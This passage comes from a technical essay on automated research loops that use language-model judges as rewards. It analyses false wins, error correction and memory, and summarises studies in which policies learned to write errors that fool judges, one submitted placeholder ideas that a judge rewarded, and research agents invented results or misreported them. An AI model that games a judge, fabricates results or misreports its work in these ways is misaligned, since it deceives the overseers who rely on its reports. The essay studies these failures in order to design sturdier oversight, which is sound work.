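| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 20.8% |

The sign of $D$ has the effect the theory predicts. The length limit on answers may have contributed to the collapse at −0.1, because a model that is getting worse can start writing answers that exceed the limit, and the training software gives those a reward of zero. The claim that noise doesn't affect the endpoint is still unresolved. The noisy runs were well behind when training stopped, and Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't show whether those runs were only improving more slowly or would have levelled off lower.

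The two rows at 0.3 have the same discrimination, but the model learned less from the judge with many false positives. Rad and colleagues take this as support for their late-training formulas. That seems to be a mistake, since those formulas favour this judge, which never rejects a correct program. Their main equation explains the result better. When only 13% of programs are correct, the judge in the third row rewards about 74% of attempts and the one in the fourth row about 4%, so the standard deviations of their rewards are 0.44 and 0.19. The equation divides the same $D$ by these numbers, so learning starts more than twice as fast under the judge in the fourth row. Automated research resembles this case because most attempts fail, so most of the judge's chances to err are chances to record a false win.

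Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of imperfect reward checkers and find that random errors mostly slow learning down. In one of these studies, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, which leaves a discrimination of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped only 30%, which the theory does not predict. In another study, El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, and found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model.

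In an apparent counterexample to this analysis, Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random, and its score on the same benchmark rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points under correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about why, and Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The training algorithm may amplify habits the model already has, or the model may have seen the test. Given the first 60% of a problem's text, it could reconstruct the rest for more than half of the benchmark. Either way, improvement under a diagnostic reward doesn't show that the judge is informative, so a control run with random verdicts would be a sensible check.

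Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics and code. Of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi found no studies that train agents on long tasks. The equations are therefore better read as a guide to what can go wrong in research loops than as a forecast.

### When some methods fool the judge more than others

The formula for the expected reward still holds if each kind of method has its own error rates, but the reassuring conclusion does not. Two hypothetical kinds of method illustrate this.

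| | Really improves ($q$) | TPR | FPR | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45 |
| Method B | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 |

A is two and a half times as likely to work as B, but B receives more reward. The judge's discrimination is 0.7 for A and 0.4 for B, so within each kind it tends to rate the versions that work higher, yet it ranks the two kinds in the wrong order.

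More data makes this worse, because averaging reduces random error but not the difference between the two false-positive rates. B has the higher average reward about 75% of the time after 20 experiments of each kind, and about 96% of the time after 100.

When improvements are rare, a small difference in the judge's FPR between two kinds of method can reverse their ranking. Suppose one kind works 5% of the time and the other 10%, and the judge's discrimination is 0.6. Doubling the success rate adds only 0.03 to the expected reward, so an FPR just over three points higher for the worse kind cancels the advantage. As the success rate $q$ approaches zero, the expected reward approaches the FPR, and the system learns which methods are easiest to mistake for improvements.

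The rates can differ for ordinary reasons. Some methods vary more from run to run. Suppose the judge reports an improvement whenever the loss falls by a fixed amount, and that amount is one standard deviation of the noise for a stable method. A version of that method with no real gain then passes about 16% of the time, while one with twice the noise passes 31% of the time. The unstable method gets almost twice as many false wins, even though the judge applies the same rule to both. Other methods may get more false wins because their baseline is hard to tune or their explanation is more persuasive.

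In a controlled experiment on arithmetic tasks, Egashira and colleagues made the checker reward wrong answers that contained the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% under a clean reward. The error rate at the start of training did not predict this result, which depended on whether the policy could produce what triggered the error. Gupta and Joshi, who cover this work in their survey, conclude from the survey as a whole that the structure of an error matters more than its rate.

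In an experiment by Yan and colleagues, described in the same survey, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while training with judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If the test contained equal numbers of right and wrong answers, 81% accuracy corresponds to a discrimination of 0.62. Random errors at that level should only have slowed learning, so the judges' errors were probably systematic.

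### Rare improvements

Even without any such pattern, most announced wins can be false. Suppose a system runs 1,000 experiments, 10% of them test real improvements, and the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3. The judge approves 90 of the 100 real improvements and 270 of the 900 failures. Only 25% of the 360 announced wins are then real, roughly the same share as in Shi and colleagues' two tasks.

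By the earlier argument this judge is quite good. Its discrimination is 0.6, and a policy that averages over thousands of verdicts will learn from it. But when part of the system acts on single verdicts, for example by choosing one parent or committing its budget to one follow-up, three out of four such choices are based on a wrong verdict.

Even if the judge caught every real improvement (a TPR of 1), the share of wins that are real would rise only slightly, to 27%. Cutting the FPR from 0.3 to 0.1 would raise it to 50%. Requiring a second verdict to agree with the first would also raise it to 50%, but only if the two verdicts' errors were independent. A judge that rereads the log of the same lucky run will probably make the same mistake again.

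### One false win in a group of failures

Training that compares attempts within a group is especially sensitive to isolated false wins. Suppose the policy proposes eight methods and all eight fail. A perfect judge gives each a reward of zero, and because the rewards don't differ, the policy learns nothing from the group. If the judge approves one method by mistake, the mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is 0.331, so the false win gets an advantage of +2.65 and each of the other seven gets −0.38.

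With yes-or-no rewards, the largest advantage an attempt in a group of eight can get is +2.65. An attempt gets this when it is the only one the judge marks as a success, whether or not the improvement is real. If the judge marks one real improvement and one false one as successes, both get +1.73, so the mistake also reduces the credit the real improvement gets.

With an FPR of only 5%, about a third of groups in which all eight methods failed will contain at least one false win. If the judge's errors are random, each method is equally likely to benefit, and the resulting updates cancel out over many groups. They still add a lot of noise, which matters when a research loop can run only a few groups. If the errors favour one kind of method, the updates accumulate towards it.

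### The luck of the winner

Selecting the best result creates false wins even when every measurement is unbiased. Suppose 20 candidates are all as good as the baseline, the system runs each of them once, and the results have normally distributed noise. The best of the 20 will look better than it is by an average of 1.87 standard deviations. With 5 candidates the figure is 1.16, and with 100 it is 2.51. If identical runs of a small network differ in loss by a standard deviation of 0.02, the winner of 20 will seem to have lowered the loss by about 0.037 on average.

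A judge that reads this number correctly but has no information about the other 19 candidates can reasonably report an improvement. The log contains no sign of the error, which comes from how the system chose which log to show. Running the winner again would reveal the error, because the second result hasn't gone through the selection and will on average show no gain.

When the candidates do differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If both quality and noise follow normal distributions, that part is

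$$\frac{s_Q^2}{s_Q^2+s_N^2},$$

where $s_Q$ is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates and $s_N$ that of the noise. If the two are equal, half of the lead over the average candidate is real. If the noise is twice as large, one fifth is. A measured reward has this problem too, but a diagnostic reward adds the judge's own variation to $s_N$.

### Correcting for known error rates

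If someone has measured the judge's error rates, it is tempting to remove their effect by calculation. Write $V$ for the verdict, 1 or 0, and replace it with

$$\hat{R}=\frac{V-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

For a real improvement, $V$ averages TPR, so $\hat{R}$ averages 1. For a method that is no better than the baseline, $V$ averages FPR, so $\hat{R}$ averages 0. The corrected reward is therefore right on average, although it is never exactly right in a single case. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, each reported win counts as 1.17 and each reported failure as −0.5. The correction also adds scatter, because the formula divides by the discrimination. When the discrimination is 0.1, the scatter grows tenfold, and averaging it out takes a hundred times as many experiments.

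Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive this formula and a second correction that needs only the rate at which the checker rejects correct answers. They tested both on mathematics problems with models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. With artificial random errors (an FPR of 0.1 and a TPR of 0.8), the corrected runs performed nearly as well as runs with clean rewards. The researchers also tried supplying the wrong error rates. The first correction worked less well when the rates were too high, because that makes the divisor too small, while the second hardly changed.

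They also made the errors depend on how an answer was formatted. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but it missed 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others. The average score on six benchmarks fell from 20.3% before training to 17.6% after training on the uncorrected rewards. With the two corrections, it rose to 31.2% and 31.9%.

The source of these large gains is unclear. When the error rates are constant, the correction subtracts one number from every reward and divides by another, which can't change the order of any two methods. Group-relative training then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by its standard deviation, which cancels the correction completely. Cai and colleagues point this out and therefore omit the division by the standard deviation. Their corrected runs thus differ from the uncorrected ones in both the reward and the algorithm,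 so some of the benefit may come from the changed algorithm. It is also unclear why the model got worse in the uncorrected run. The checker's discrimination was at least 0.35 for every format, so under the simple theory the model should have improved slowly.

Their tests with real checkers are closer to a research loop. For all four models, using a language model's verdict as the reward gave a lower average score than using a fixed rule. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 12.6% before training to 8.7% with the language model's verdict, but rose to 15.9% with the rule. Applying the second correction to the rule raised that to 17.3%. However, this correction deals with correct answers that the rule rejects, while a judge of experiments mostly makes the opposite error of accepting what it should reject.

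### Why the rates do not stay known

The correction can undo a reversed ranking if it uses a separate TPR and FPR for each kind of method. For the hypothetical methods A and B, it recovers the true success rates of 0.5 and 0.2 from average rewards of 0.45 and 0.58. In practice, a developer would more likely test the judge on a mixed sample. An even mix of A and B gives a TPR of 0.83 and an FPR of 0.35, which look respectable. But correcting with these averages gives estimated success rates of 0.22 for A and 0.48 for B, nearly the reverse of the true rates.

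Averages also go out of date as the policy learns. Suppose the policy starts with 90% A and 10% B, and the reward gradually moves it to 10% A and 90% B while the judge stays the same.

| | At the start | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Methods that really improve | 47% | 23% |
| Average reward | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 47% |
| Judge's TPR | 80% | 88% |
| Share of improvements estimated with the starting rates | 47% | 63% |

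The reward rises while the share of real improvements halves. The correction was exact at the start, but it now overstates that share almost threefold. A judge's error rate depends on the methods it judges, and training changes those methods. In a real example from the survey, which did not involve training, a checker's false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the model it was checking got stronger.

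Cai and colleagues keep their estimate current by sending about 10% of the rejected answers to a second model throughout training. A research loop could do something similar for false wins by repeating a random sample of the experiments its judge approved, though each check would require a full experiment. Up-to-date averages still wouldn't separate A from B. Cai and colleagues show that if errors depend on features of an answer beyond its correctness, a bias remains, and its size depends on how closely those features match what the policy is learning to produce. In a study by Zhu and Kang that Gupta and Joshi describe, the wrong labels came from the model's own typical mistakes, and the second correction failed even with the true error rates.

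## What happens when a system is optimised against a judge

Training can move a policy towards kinds of method that a judge already overrates. It can also teach the policy to make new errors that fool the judge more often than its old ones did.

Suppose a policy proposes a hundred attention gates, none of which works, and the judge wrongly approves thirty. The approved failures probably have something in common, such as a smooth loss curve or a confident explanation of why the gate should help. They earn the same reward as real successes, so training reinforces whatever the failures have in common. The next hundred failures contain more of it, and the judge approves more than thirty. The policy doesn't have to intend to deceive the judge or see its instructions, because it gradually learns from the rewards what the judge accepts. If convincing failures are easier to produce than real improvements,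 the policy will mostly learn to produce convincing failures.

### An experiment with a hidden answer key

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured this effect on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Arithmetic is very different from research, but every problem has a known answer, so Zhou could check the judge's assessments against those answers throughout training.

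The main policy was Qwen3-4B, a small open model. In each round it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model then judged each answer, given the question and a short explanation but not the correct solution. For each question, the training algorithm, direct preference optimisation (DPO), paired an answer the judge had accepted with one it had rejected, and adjusted the policy to make the accepted answer more likely relative to the other. Zhou ran two rounds and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. Separate code checked the policy's answers to 1,319 test questions against the official solutions, and neither the judge nor the training algorithm had access to the results.

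Zhou also prevented the policy from reasoning step by step, because a policy that is nearly always right leaves few errors for a judge to accept. Qwen3 models get roughly 76% to 88% of such problems right when they can write out their reasoning, but the 4B model got only 21% right without it.

After training, the judge accepted 93.8% of the answers, up from 71.6%, while the share of correct answers went from 20.9% to 20.2%. In a longer run of five rounds, the judge's pass rate stayed near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

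Zhou kept the original judge fixed and gave it the policy's wrong answers from before and after training. The judge's false-positive rate rose from 65% to 89% on a subset of 128 test questions. With an 8B model it rose from 44% to 93%. The policy was making about as many mistakes as before, but the mistakes had become more convincing. They were also neatly laid out and shorter on average, so the policy hadn't simply learned to write more.

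The error rates before training may explain why this happened. About 72% of the answers the judge accepted were wrong, as were nearly all of those it rejected. Most of the training pairs therefore probably contained two wrong answers, and the policy could learn from such a pair only which kind of wrong answer the judge preferred.

This judge's discrimination was 0.31 at the start, so under Rad and colleagues' theory the policy should have slowly improved. But that theory assumes random errors, and this judge's errors depended on features of the answer that the policy could change. The judge was not the only reason accuracy stayed flat. In a control run, Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded exact matches with the official solution. Accuracy rose by only three percentage points, so even a perfect reward taught this policy little arithmetic in the time available. Training on the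 judge's verdicts raised the judge's pass rate by 14 points with no gain in accuracy, while training on exact matches changed the gap between pass rate and accuracy by less than one point.

The effect also varied between models. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise significantly in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, whose judge initially accepted only 13% of wrong answers. A policy can apparently miss the judge's weak spots by chance, or find them less easily when the judge is strict.

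### How far the judge and the truth can separate

The size of the gap depends on how many wrong answers there are to accept. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy and $p$ the share of answers the judge accepts. As with the expected reward of a method,

$$p=a\cdot\text{TPR}+(1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}.$$

Subtracting $a$ from both sides gives the gap between the judge's opinion and the truth:

$$p-a=(1-a)\cdot\text{FPR}-a\,(1-\text{TPR})\le 1-a.$$

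The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. The gap reaches its maximum, the policy's error rate $1-a$, when the judge accepts everything.

Zhou calls this bound falsifiable, but it is only falsifiable if $a$ is the accuracy from before training, on the assumption that training leaves accuracy roughly unchanged. If $a$ is the policy's current accuracy, the bound can't fail, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%. How close the gap comes to the bound is the more interesting result.

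| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on the gap | Gap after training | FPR after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, no reasoning | 20.9% | 0.791 | 0.735 | 91% |
| 8B model, no reasoning | 32.0% | 0.680 | 0.620 | 93% |
| 4B model, with reasoning | 83.6% | 0.164 | 0.086 | 54% |
| 4B model, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 0.107 | −0.041 | Not reported |

TruthfulQA is a set of factual questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions from models. Its negative gap means the judge accepted fewer answers than were correct.

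The gap in the third row is small because the policy produces few wrong answers, not because the judge is good. The judge still accepts more than half of the wrong answers it sees. This row also comes from a single run on a variant of the arithmetic problems. A research loop is usually closer to the first row. If one proposed method in ten improves on the baseline, the ceiling on the gap is 0.9, and the success rate measured by the judge could in principle reach 100% without any change in the methods' quality.

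### Why a panel of judges did not help

If each judge had different weaknesses, a policy that learned to fool one would still fail with the others. Zhou tested this by scoring the 4B policy's answers with judges that were not used in its training. The figures below come from one of the three training runs.

| Judge | FPR before training | FPR after | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
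|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all must accept | 44% | 55% | 0.31 | 0.09 |

The errors carried over to every judge, although Llama's false-positive rate rose much less than the others'. The unanimous panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers in this run and 65% on average over the three runs. If its members had erred independently, it would have accepted about 47%. Its rate was almost the same as its strictest member's, so the other two judges added very little protection.

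Zhou explains this with a model in which every judge responds only to how plausible an answer looks. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, so is any panel in which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. A majority vote and a unanimity rule both have this property, so a policy that learns to write more plausible errors will get them past either. The conclusion depends on judges responding only to plausibility. Real judges presumably differ in other ways too, and the correlations Zhou measured between their verdicts on wrong answers were moderate, from 0.29 to 0.38.

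Using the panel as the reward during training raised the share of wrong answers accepted by all three judges from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%. By learning to satisfy three different judges at once, the policy seems to have found errors that judges in general accept.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Optimising against a judge can inflate its scores even when the policy's weights don't change. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, judge them itself, and keep the one it rated highest. With a single program per problem, the judge's pass rate was 20 percentage points higher than the pass rate on hidden unit tests. When the judge chose from 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

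This procedure is essentially the selection step of an evolutionary search, so a loop that never trains its language model is still exposed.

The result also depended heavily on how Zhou worded the judge's instructions. On the same programs, a Llama judge's pass rate was 11 points below the true success rate with strict instructions and 72 points above it with lenient ones.

### Making the judge answer first

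Zhou found a remedy that worked, at least for arithmetic. It required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the candidate's, and counted the candidate as correct only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the candidate's answer the whole time. Stronger instructions alone had been much less effective. The standard judge was already told to solve each problem independently, and a version also told to recompute the answer and reject the candidate when uncertain still accepted 71.9% of the trained policy's wrong answers.

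The reasoning behind this is simple. If the judge reaches its answer independently, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake itself. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate on those problems:

$$\text{FPR}\le 1-\text{solve accuracy}.$$

Qwen3-4B solved 93% of the problems when it worked alone, so if it judged answers by comparing them with its own solutions, it would accept at most 7% of wrong answers. As a judge it accepted 71.9%, so the candidate's answer must be influencing it regardless of its instructions, an effect Zhou calls anchoring.

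Hiding the candidate answer from the judge until the judge had given its own worked equally well. On the full test set, this version accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. In three training runs that used it as the reward, it accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, before or after training. This stopped the policy from learning to fool the judge, but the policy's accuracy at arithmetic hardly changed here either.

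Zhou attributes the improvement to the order of the steps alone, but the judge that solved the problems first may also have had more room to calculate. The standard judge could write at most 256 tokens, or word fragments. In the experiment with Gemma, the judge that solved problems blind could write 2,048 and had its reasoning mode switched on. Room to reason matters a great deal, since Qwen3-4B gets 21% of problems right when it can't reason and 93% as a blind solver. Either explanation supports having the judge solve the problem before it compares answers.

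Having the judge answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem itself. In the coding experiment, answering first reduced the 8B judge's gap from 0.38 to 0.23 when it chose from 16 programs. The 1.7B judge's own solutions were mostly wrong, and its gap grew from 0.59 to 0.64.

### Committing to a verdict on an experiment

Applying this rule to research is an extrapolation, because Zhou tested it only on problems with checkable answers. A natural version would give the judge the raw outputs of an experiment, such as the training logs and score files for the new method and the baseline, without the agent's account of them. The judge would write down whether the method improved on the baseline and by how much, and only then read the agent's claim. The agent would earn the reward if its claim agreed with what the judge had written. For the attention gate, the judge would report a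 loss of 4.41 against 4.57 from the logs before reading the agent's claim that the gate helps with long texts.

This should work well against persuasion. The agent could no longer gain by making a failed run sound good, because the judge would have reached its verdict before reading the agent's description. The method should also catch plain misreporting, since a loss in a log is about as exact as the answer to an arithmetic problem.

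Committing first would do less about a judge's own errors. An arithmetic problem has many wrong answers, so a judge that makes a mistake will rarely make the same one as the candidate. That is probably why the measured rate of 1.2% is so far below the 7% limit. A yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, so whenever the judge mistakes a failure for an improvement, it agrees with an agent that made the same claim. If a judge reading raw logs calls 30% of failures improvements, committing first leaves its false-positive rate at 30%. A lucky run would also mislead both the judge and the agent. Asking the judge to commit to the size of the effect, and to whether there were enough runs to establish it, would make accidental agreement less likely, but it would also require a rule for how closely the judge's and agent's estimates must match.

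Raw outputs are only as trustworthy as the code that wrote them, and in automated research the agent usually writes that code.

### Agent Laboratory and AgentRxiv

*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system that uses a language model's score to select its programs and reports. A person supplies the research idea, and language-model agents then review the literature, run experiments and write a paper.

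The experimental stage keeps a small pool of programs. At each step it picks one at random, has a model edit or rewrite it, and runs the result. If the program runs successfully, another model reads the research plan, the code and the output, and gives a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the code and output match the plan. High-scoring programs enter the pool and replace weaker ones. After each successful run, the agent also reflects on how to increase its score. Schmidgall and colleagues contrast this with AIDE, an earlier system for data-science competitions that scores each program directly by its accuracy. A score for matching the plan makes sense when the plan is to test an idea that may not work, because an honest test can still get full marks if the idea fails. But a program that prints the hoped-for numbers without computing them may also look like a good match.

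In the writing stage, a model similarly edits the report repeatedly, and an automated reviewer scores it using the criteria of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In earlier work, this kind of reviewer was 65% accurate at predicting which of 500 real conference submissions had been accepted, compared with 66% for human reviewers.

The automated reviewer did much worse on the system's own papers. Agent Laboratory wrote 15 papers, covering five questions with three language models, and ten doctoral students reviewed three each. The automated reviewer gave the papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while the students gave them 3.8. The reviewer and the students ranked the three models in opposite orders, although the differences between models were small.

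| Model writing the papers | Automated reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.2 | 3.5 |
| o1-mini | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| o1-preview | 5.9 | 4.0 |

This is what one would expect if the system had learned to write for its reviewer, but it isn't proof. The automated reviewer might overrate any paper by a language model, even one that nobody had revised to raise its score. All 15 papers went through the same revision process, so the comparison can't distinguish between the two explanations.

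A follow-up project came closer to identifying a harmful effect. Schmidgall and Moor (2025), in *AgentRxiv*, gave copies of Agent Laboratory a shared archive for posting reports and reading earlier ones, and asked them to find prompting techniques that would raise GPT-4o mini's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Some of the system's papers reported results that did not match the experiments.

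One cause was an automatic repair step that tried to remove errors by any means when a program crashed, and sometimes replaced the core of the method with a placeholder. Some programs had no working experiment but printed realistic progress messages and accuracies, using random values to decide which answers counted as correct, so reading the output logs was not enough to detect the problem. In other cases, the code failed and the system ran out of attempts. It usually reported the failure, but occasionally it made up results.

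Schmidgall and Moor speculate that the scoring of reports was partly responsible. The system passes its top-scoring report to the final stages, and a report that claims higher accuracy probably gets a better review. Suppose that one draft in ten contains an invented result and that the reviewer always prefers such a draft. If the system writes five drafts and keeps the top-scoring one, 41% of its final reports will contain an invented result, even though the writing model still invents results in only one draft in ten.

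The conjecture is plausible but untested. Schmidgall and Moor don't say how often reports were mismatched or compare the system with a version that doesn't score its reports. The faulty repair step would also have caused problems under any scoring rule. Their headline result, an increase from 70.2% to 78.2%, is more reliable because people checked each program's code and output before reporting an accuracy.

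*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) provides some support for the conjecture. It tested whether AI reviewers respond to changes in a paper's text alone. A language model rewrote 60 papers once, without optimising against a particular reviewer. For each of three AI reviewers, more scores rose than fell. Many of the additions it made were interpretations with no basis in the findings. Reviewers of this kind can evidently reward claims that a paper's experiments don't support, which is the weakness the conjecture requires.

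### Idea generators that left the answer blank

In *Debate as Reward*, Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026) provide a well-documented case of reward hacking in a system trained for part of the research process. They trained Qwen2.5-14B to propose a method for a given research question. Each question came from a published paper, and a judge compared the model's idea with that paper's abstract. The reward was 1 if the core method matched and 0 otherwise. Nobody ran any experiments, so the judge assessed only the ideas.

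Unlike Zhou's judge, this one was given the correct answer, but the policy still learned to exploit it. Some ideas became very long, others vague and generic, and others full of specific but irrelevant detail. In some cases the policy submitted a placeholder such as "... your answer here ..." in place of an idea. The judge filled in the missing idea from the abstract, found that it matched the abstract, and gave it a score of 1.

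In that run, the average reward stayed near zero for six epochs (passes through the training data), then rose sharply and settled near 1.0 by the eleventh. Salimi and colleagues found the exploit behind this rise by reading the outputs that had earned full reward. On a chart, the rise alone would have looked like a breakthrough. The long flat period may have helped the exploit take over, because an attempt gets the most credit when it is the only one in its group to earn a reward. The training also had no KL penalty.

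They tried more than 50 prompting strategies for the judge and ended up with a panel of three agents, all running on the same language model. Two analysts break the idea and the abstract into their technical components and debate whether the two match. An evaluator then reads the debate and decides. They tested each version on 177 examples from earlier training runs, including hacked ones, which seven experts had labelled.

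| Judge | Approvals that were correct | Good ideas approved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 85% | 49% | 82% |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 100% | 30% | 78% |

The panel eliminated false positives by approving far fewer ideas, and by some measures it is the worse judge. The published figures imply that about 55 of the 177 examples were good ideas, which gives the single judge a false-positive rate of about 4% and a discrimination of about 0.45, compared with 0.30 for the panel. This lower discrimination would count against the panel if errors were random, but Salimi and colleagues argue that training will push a policy towards false positives, so rejecting some good ideas does less harm than rewarding bad ones. Their experience with placeholders, where one exploit took over the whole run, supports this.

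The perfect score may overstate the panel's reliability, because the panel approved only about 17 examples per run. If 15% of its approvals were wrong in the long run, it would have about a 6% chance of making no mistakes in 17. The researchers also used the same 177 examples to refine the prompts, and a newly trained policy may find exploits that none of those examples contain.

There is some evidence that the policy learned something useful from the final system. On 30 open research questions, experts rated the trained model's ideas 3.43 out of 5 for novelty and 3.38 for expected effectiveness, compared with 2.83 and 2.93 for the original model. Feasibility fell slightly, from 3.29 to 3.13. The trained model chose the best of ten ideas for each question, so part of the gain may come from this selection. Salimi and colleagues compared the panel with the single judge only on the labelled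 examples. Comparing their effects on training would require training the same policy against each and having experts rate both sets of ideas.

### Evidence from agents that run experiments

No controlled study appears to have trained a research agent on a language model's diagnoses while separately tracking the quality of the agent's methods. The evidence comes from agents that were not optimised against a judge, and from one study that trained agents on a different kind of model-generated reward.

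Agents that have not been optimised against a judge seem to make little effort to fool one. Fei and colleagues found no deliberate exploitation of the judge in their runs, where the agents never saw the scoring criteria. The closest case was an agent that supported its conclusion with a classifier's score on simulated data, after setting the strength of the simulated effect by hand. Kirgis and colleagues read the model calls and all the code from their two case studies and found no significant reward hacking, although 7 of 11 people they had asked expected the agent to cherry-pick its results or search for significant ones. The agents dropped their more marketable claims in favour of negative results. Subagents misreported results five times, and the supervising agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught every case. These findings are consistent with Zhou's account, in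 which convincing errors come from optimisation, but they are weak evidence of how the same agents would behave after thousands of rewards from a judge.

The closest thing to a controlled study is *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, which trained agents to write programs for data-science competitions. In one version, a language model read the agent's program and predicted its score, and this prediction was the reward. Another version ran every program and used its real score as the reward. The researchers then tested all the agents on new competitions by running their programs and checking where the results would have placed on the public leaderboard.

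| Training reward | 4B agent, leaderboard percentile | 9B agent, leaderboard percentile |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| Predicted scores only | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| Real scores only | 15.2 | 18.8 |
| Predicted scores, corrected using real runs for about 10% of groups | 16.4 | 21.6 |

Training on predictions alone produced about 70% of the improvement that real scores did, using less than a third of the computing time. So optimising against a fallible model doesn't always end as it did in Zhou's experiment. The predictions must have carried information about which programs were better, and the agents didn't exploit the errors enough to cancel the benefit.

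The accompanying theory gives a reason for caution about longer training. It splits the error in a predicted score into random noise and bias, the part that remains after averaging many predictions for the same program. The theory's upper bound on the gap between the trained agent and the best possible agent includes a term proportional to $B^2$, where $B$ is the largest bias for any program the agent could write, and more training doesn't shrink this term. Those programs include ones that the agent would write only after a long search for high scores, so a small average bias at the start of training is only weak evidence that $B$ is small.

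These rewards also differ from a diagnosis in that the model predicted each score before the program had run, without any results to read. A judge of finished experiments has the results, which should make it more accurate. But it may also have to read the agent's own description of them, which the agent can learn to make more persuasive. These rewards could therefore be either easier or harder to exploit than a diagnosis.

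## How wrong diagnoses persist in memory and later experiments

Many research agents learn without changing their model's weights, by writing notes on each experiment and reading some of them before planning the next. A wrong diagnosis in those notes keeps influencing the agent's plans until a later result contradicts it, and the agent often chooses experiments that would not produce such a result.

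### From one result to the next choice

Suppose an attention gate helps, but an unlucky random starting point gives it a loss of 4.60 in its first test, against a baseline of 4.57. The table shows how this result moves through the agent's memory.

| Step | What happens | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The network with the gate ends at 4.60. | One unlucky run hides a real gain. |
| Diagnosis | The judge writes that the gate blocks useful distant text. | Nobody has tested this cause. |
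| Lesson | The agent stores "gates hurt long-range attention". | The size of the difference and the number of runs are gone. |
| Retrieval | The agent plans another attention layer, and the system fetches the note. | A remark about one gate now covers all gates. |
| Next choice | The agent tries something else. | No further experiment tests a gate. |

Some systems deliberately discard evidence when they record lessons. *Camyla* (Gao, Li et al., 2026) describes a system that designs neural networks for outlining organs and lesions in medical scans. After each trial, a model writes two or three sentences on what changed and why the score moved, and later agents no longer see the raw logs. This compression helps, since the full system beat the best existing network on four of five datasets, compared with two when the researchers gave the agents raw logs instead.

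The short notes can still contain conclusions that the trial did not establish. According to one abridged record, a boundary-refinement module and extra channels "both hurt" the score. The trial added both at once, so it could not show that each was harmful, and an agent that reads only the note can't find that out.

### Why later results seldom remove the error

A judge that recognises 80% of real improvements would dismiss one good idea in five after the first test. A second independent test of the dismissed ideas would reduce the loss to one in 25, but an agent has no reason to run it if its memory lists the question as answered.

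Camyla's rule for dividing experiments among competing proposals has a similar effect. Each proposal $i$ gets the score

$$Q_i+c\,(1+Q_i)^3\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n_i},$$

where $Q_i$ is the average quality of its trials so far, from −1 to 1 with 0 for baseline level, $n_i$ is the number of those trials, $N$ is a total that grows with every trial, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is a bonus for exploring proposals with few trials. At $Q_i=-0.5$ the bonus is an eighth of what it would be at baseline level, so a proposal that starts badly gets little further testing. That saves effort if the early trials reflect the idea, but it buries a good idea whose first implementation had a bug.

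False wins persist because the agent keeps experimenting but rarely tests the original claim again. If the agent mistakes a useless gate for an improvement, its next experiment may compare the gate plus a new normalisation step with the gate alone. Both networks contain the gate, so the comparison doesn't test whether it helps, even if the agent interprets the result correctly. Shi and colleagues found that 60% of follow-ups on the nanoGPT speedrun built on an improvement that was not real, and many experiments there may have been of this kind.

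The lucky score can also cause new errors. If the useless gate scored 4.41 by chance and would normally score 4.57, a change that lowers the loss by 0.05 will score about 4.52. The agent will probably compare this with 4.41 and record that the change made things worse.

### Whether lessons carry luck into the next decision

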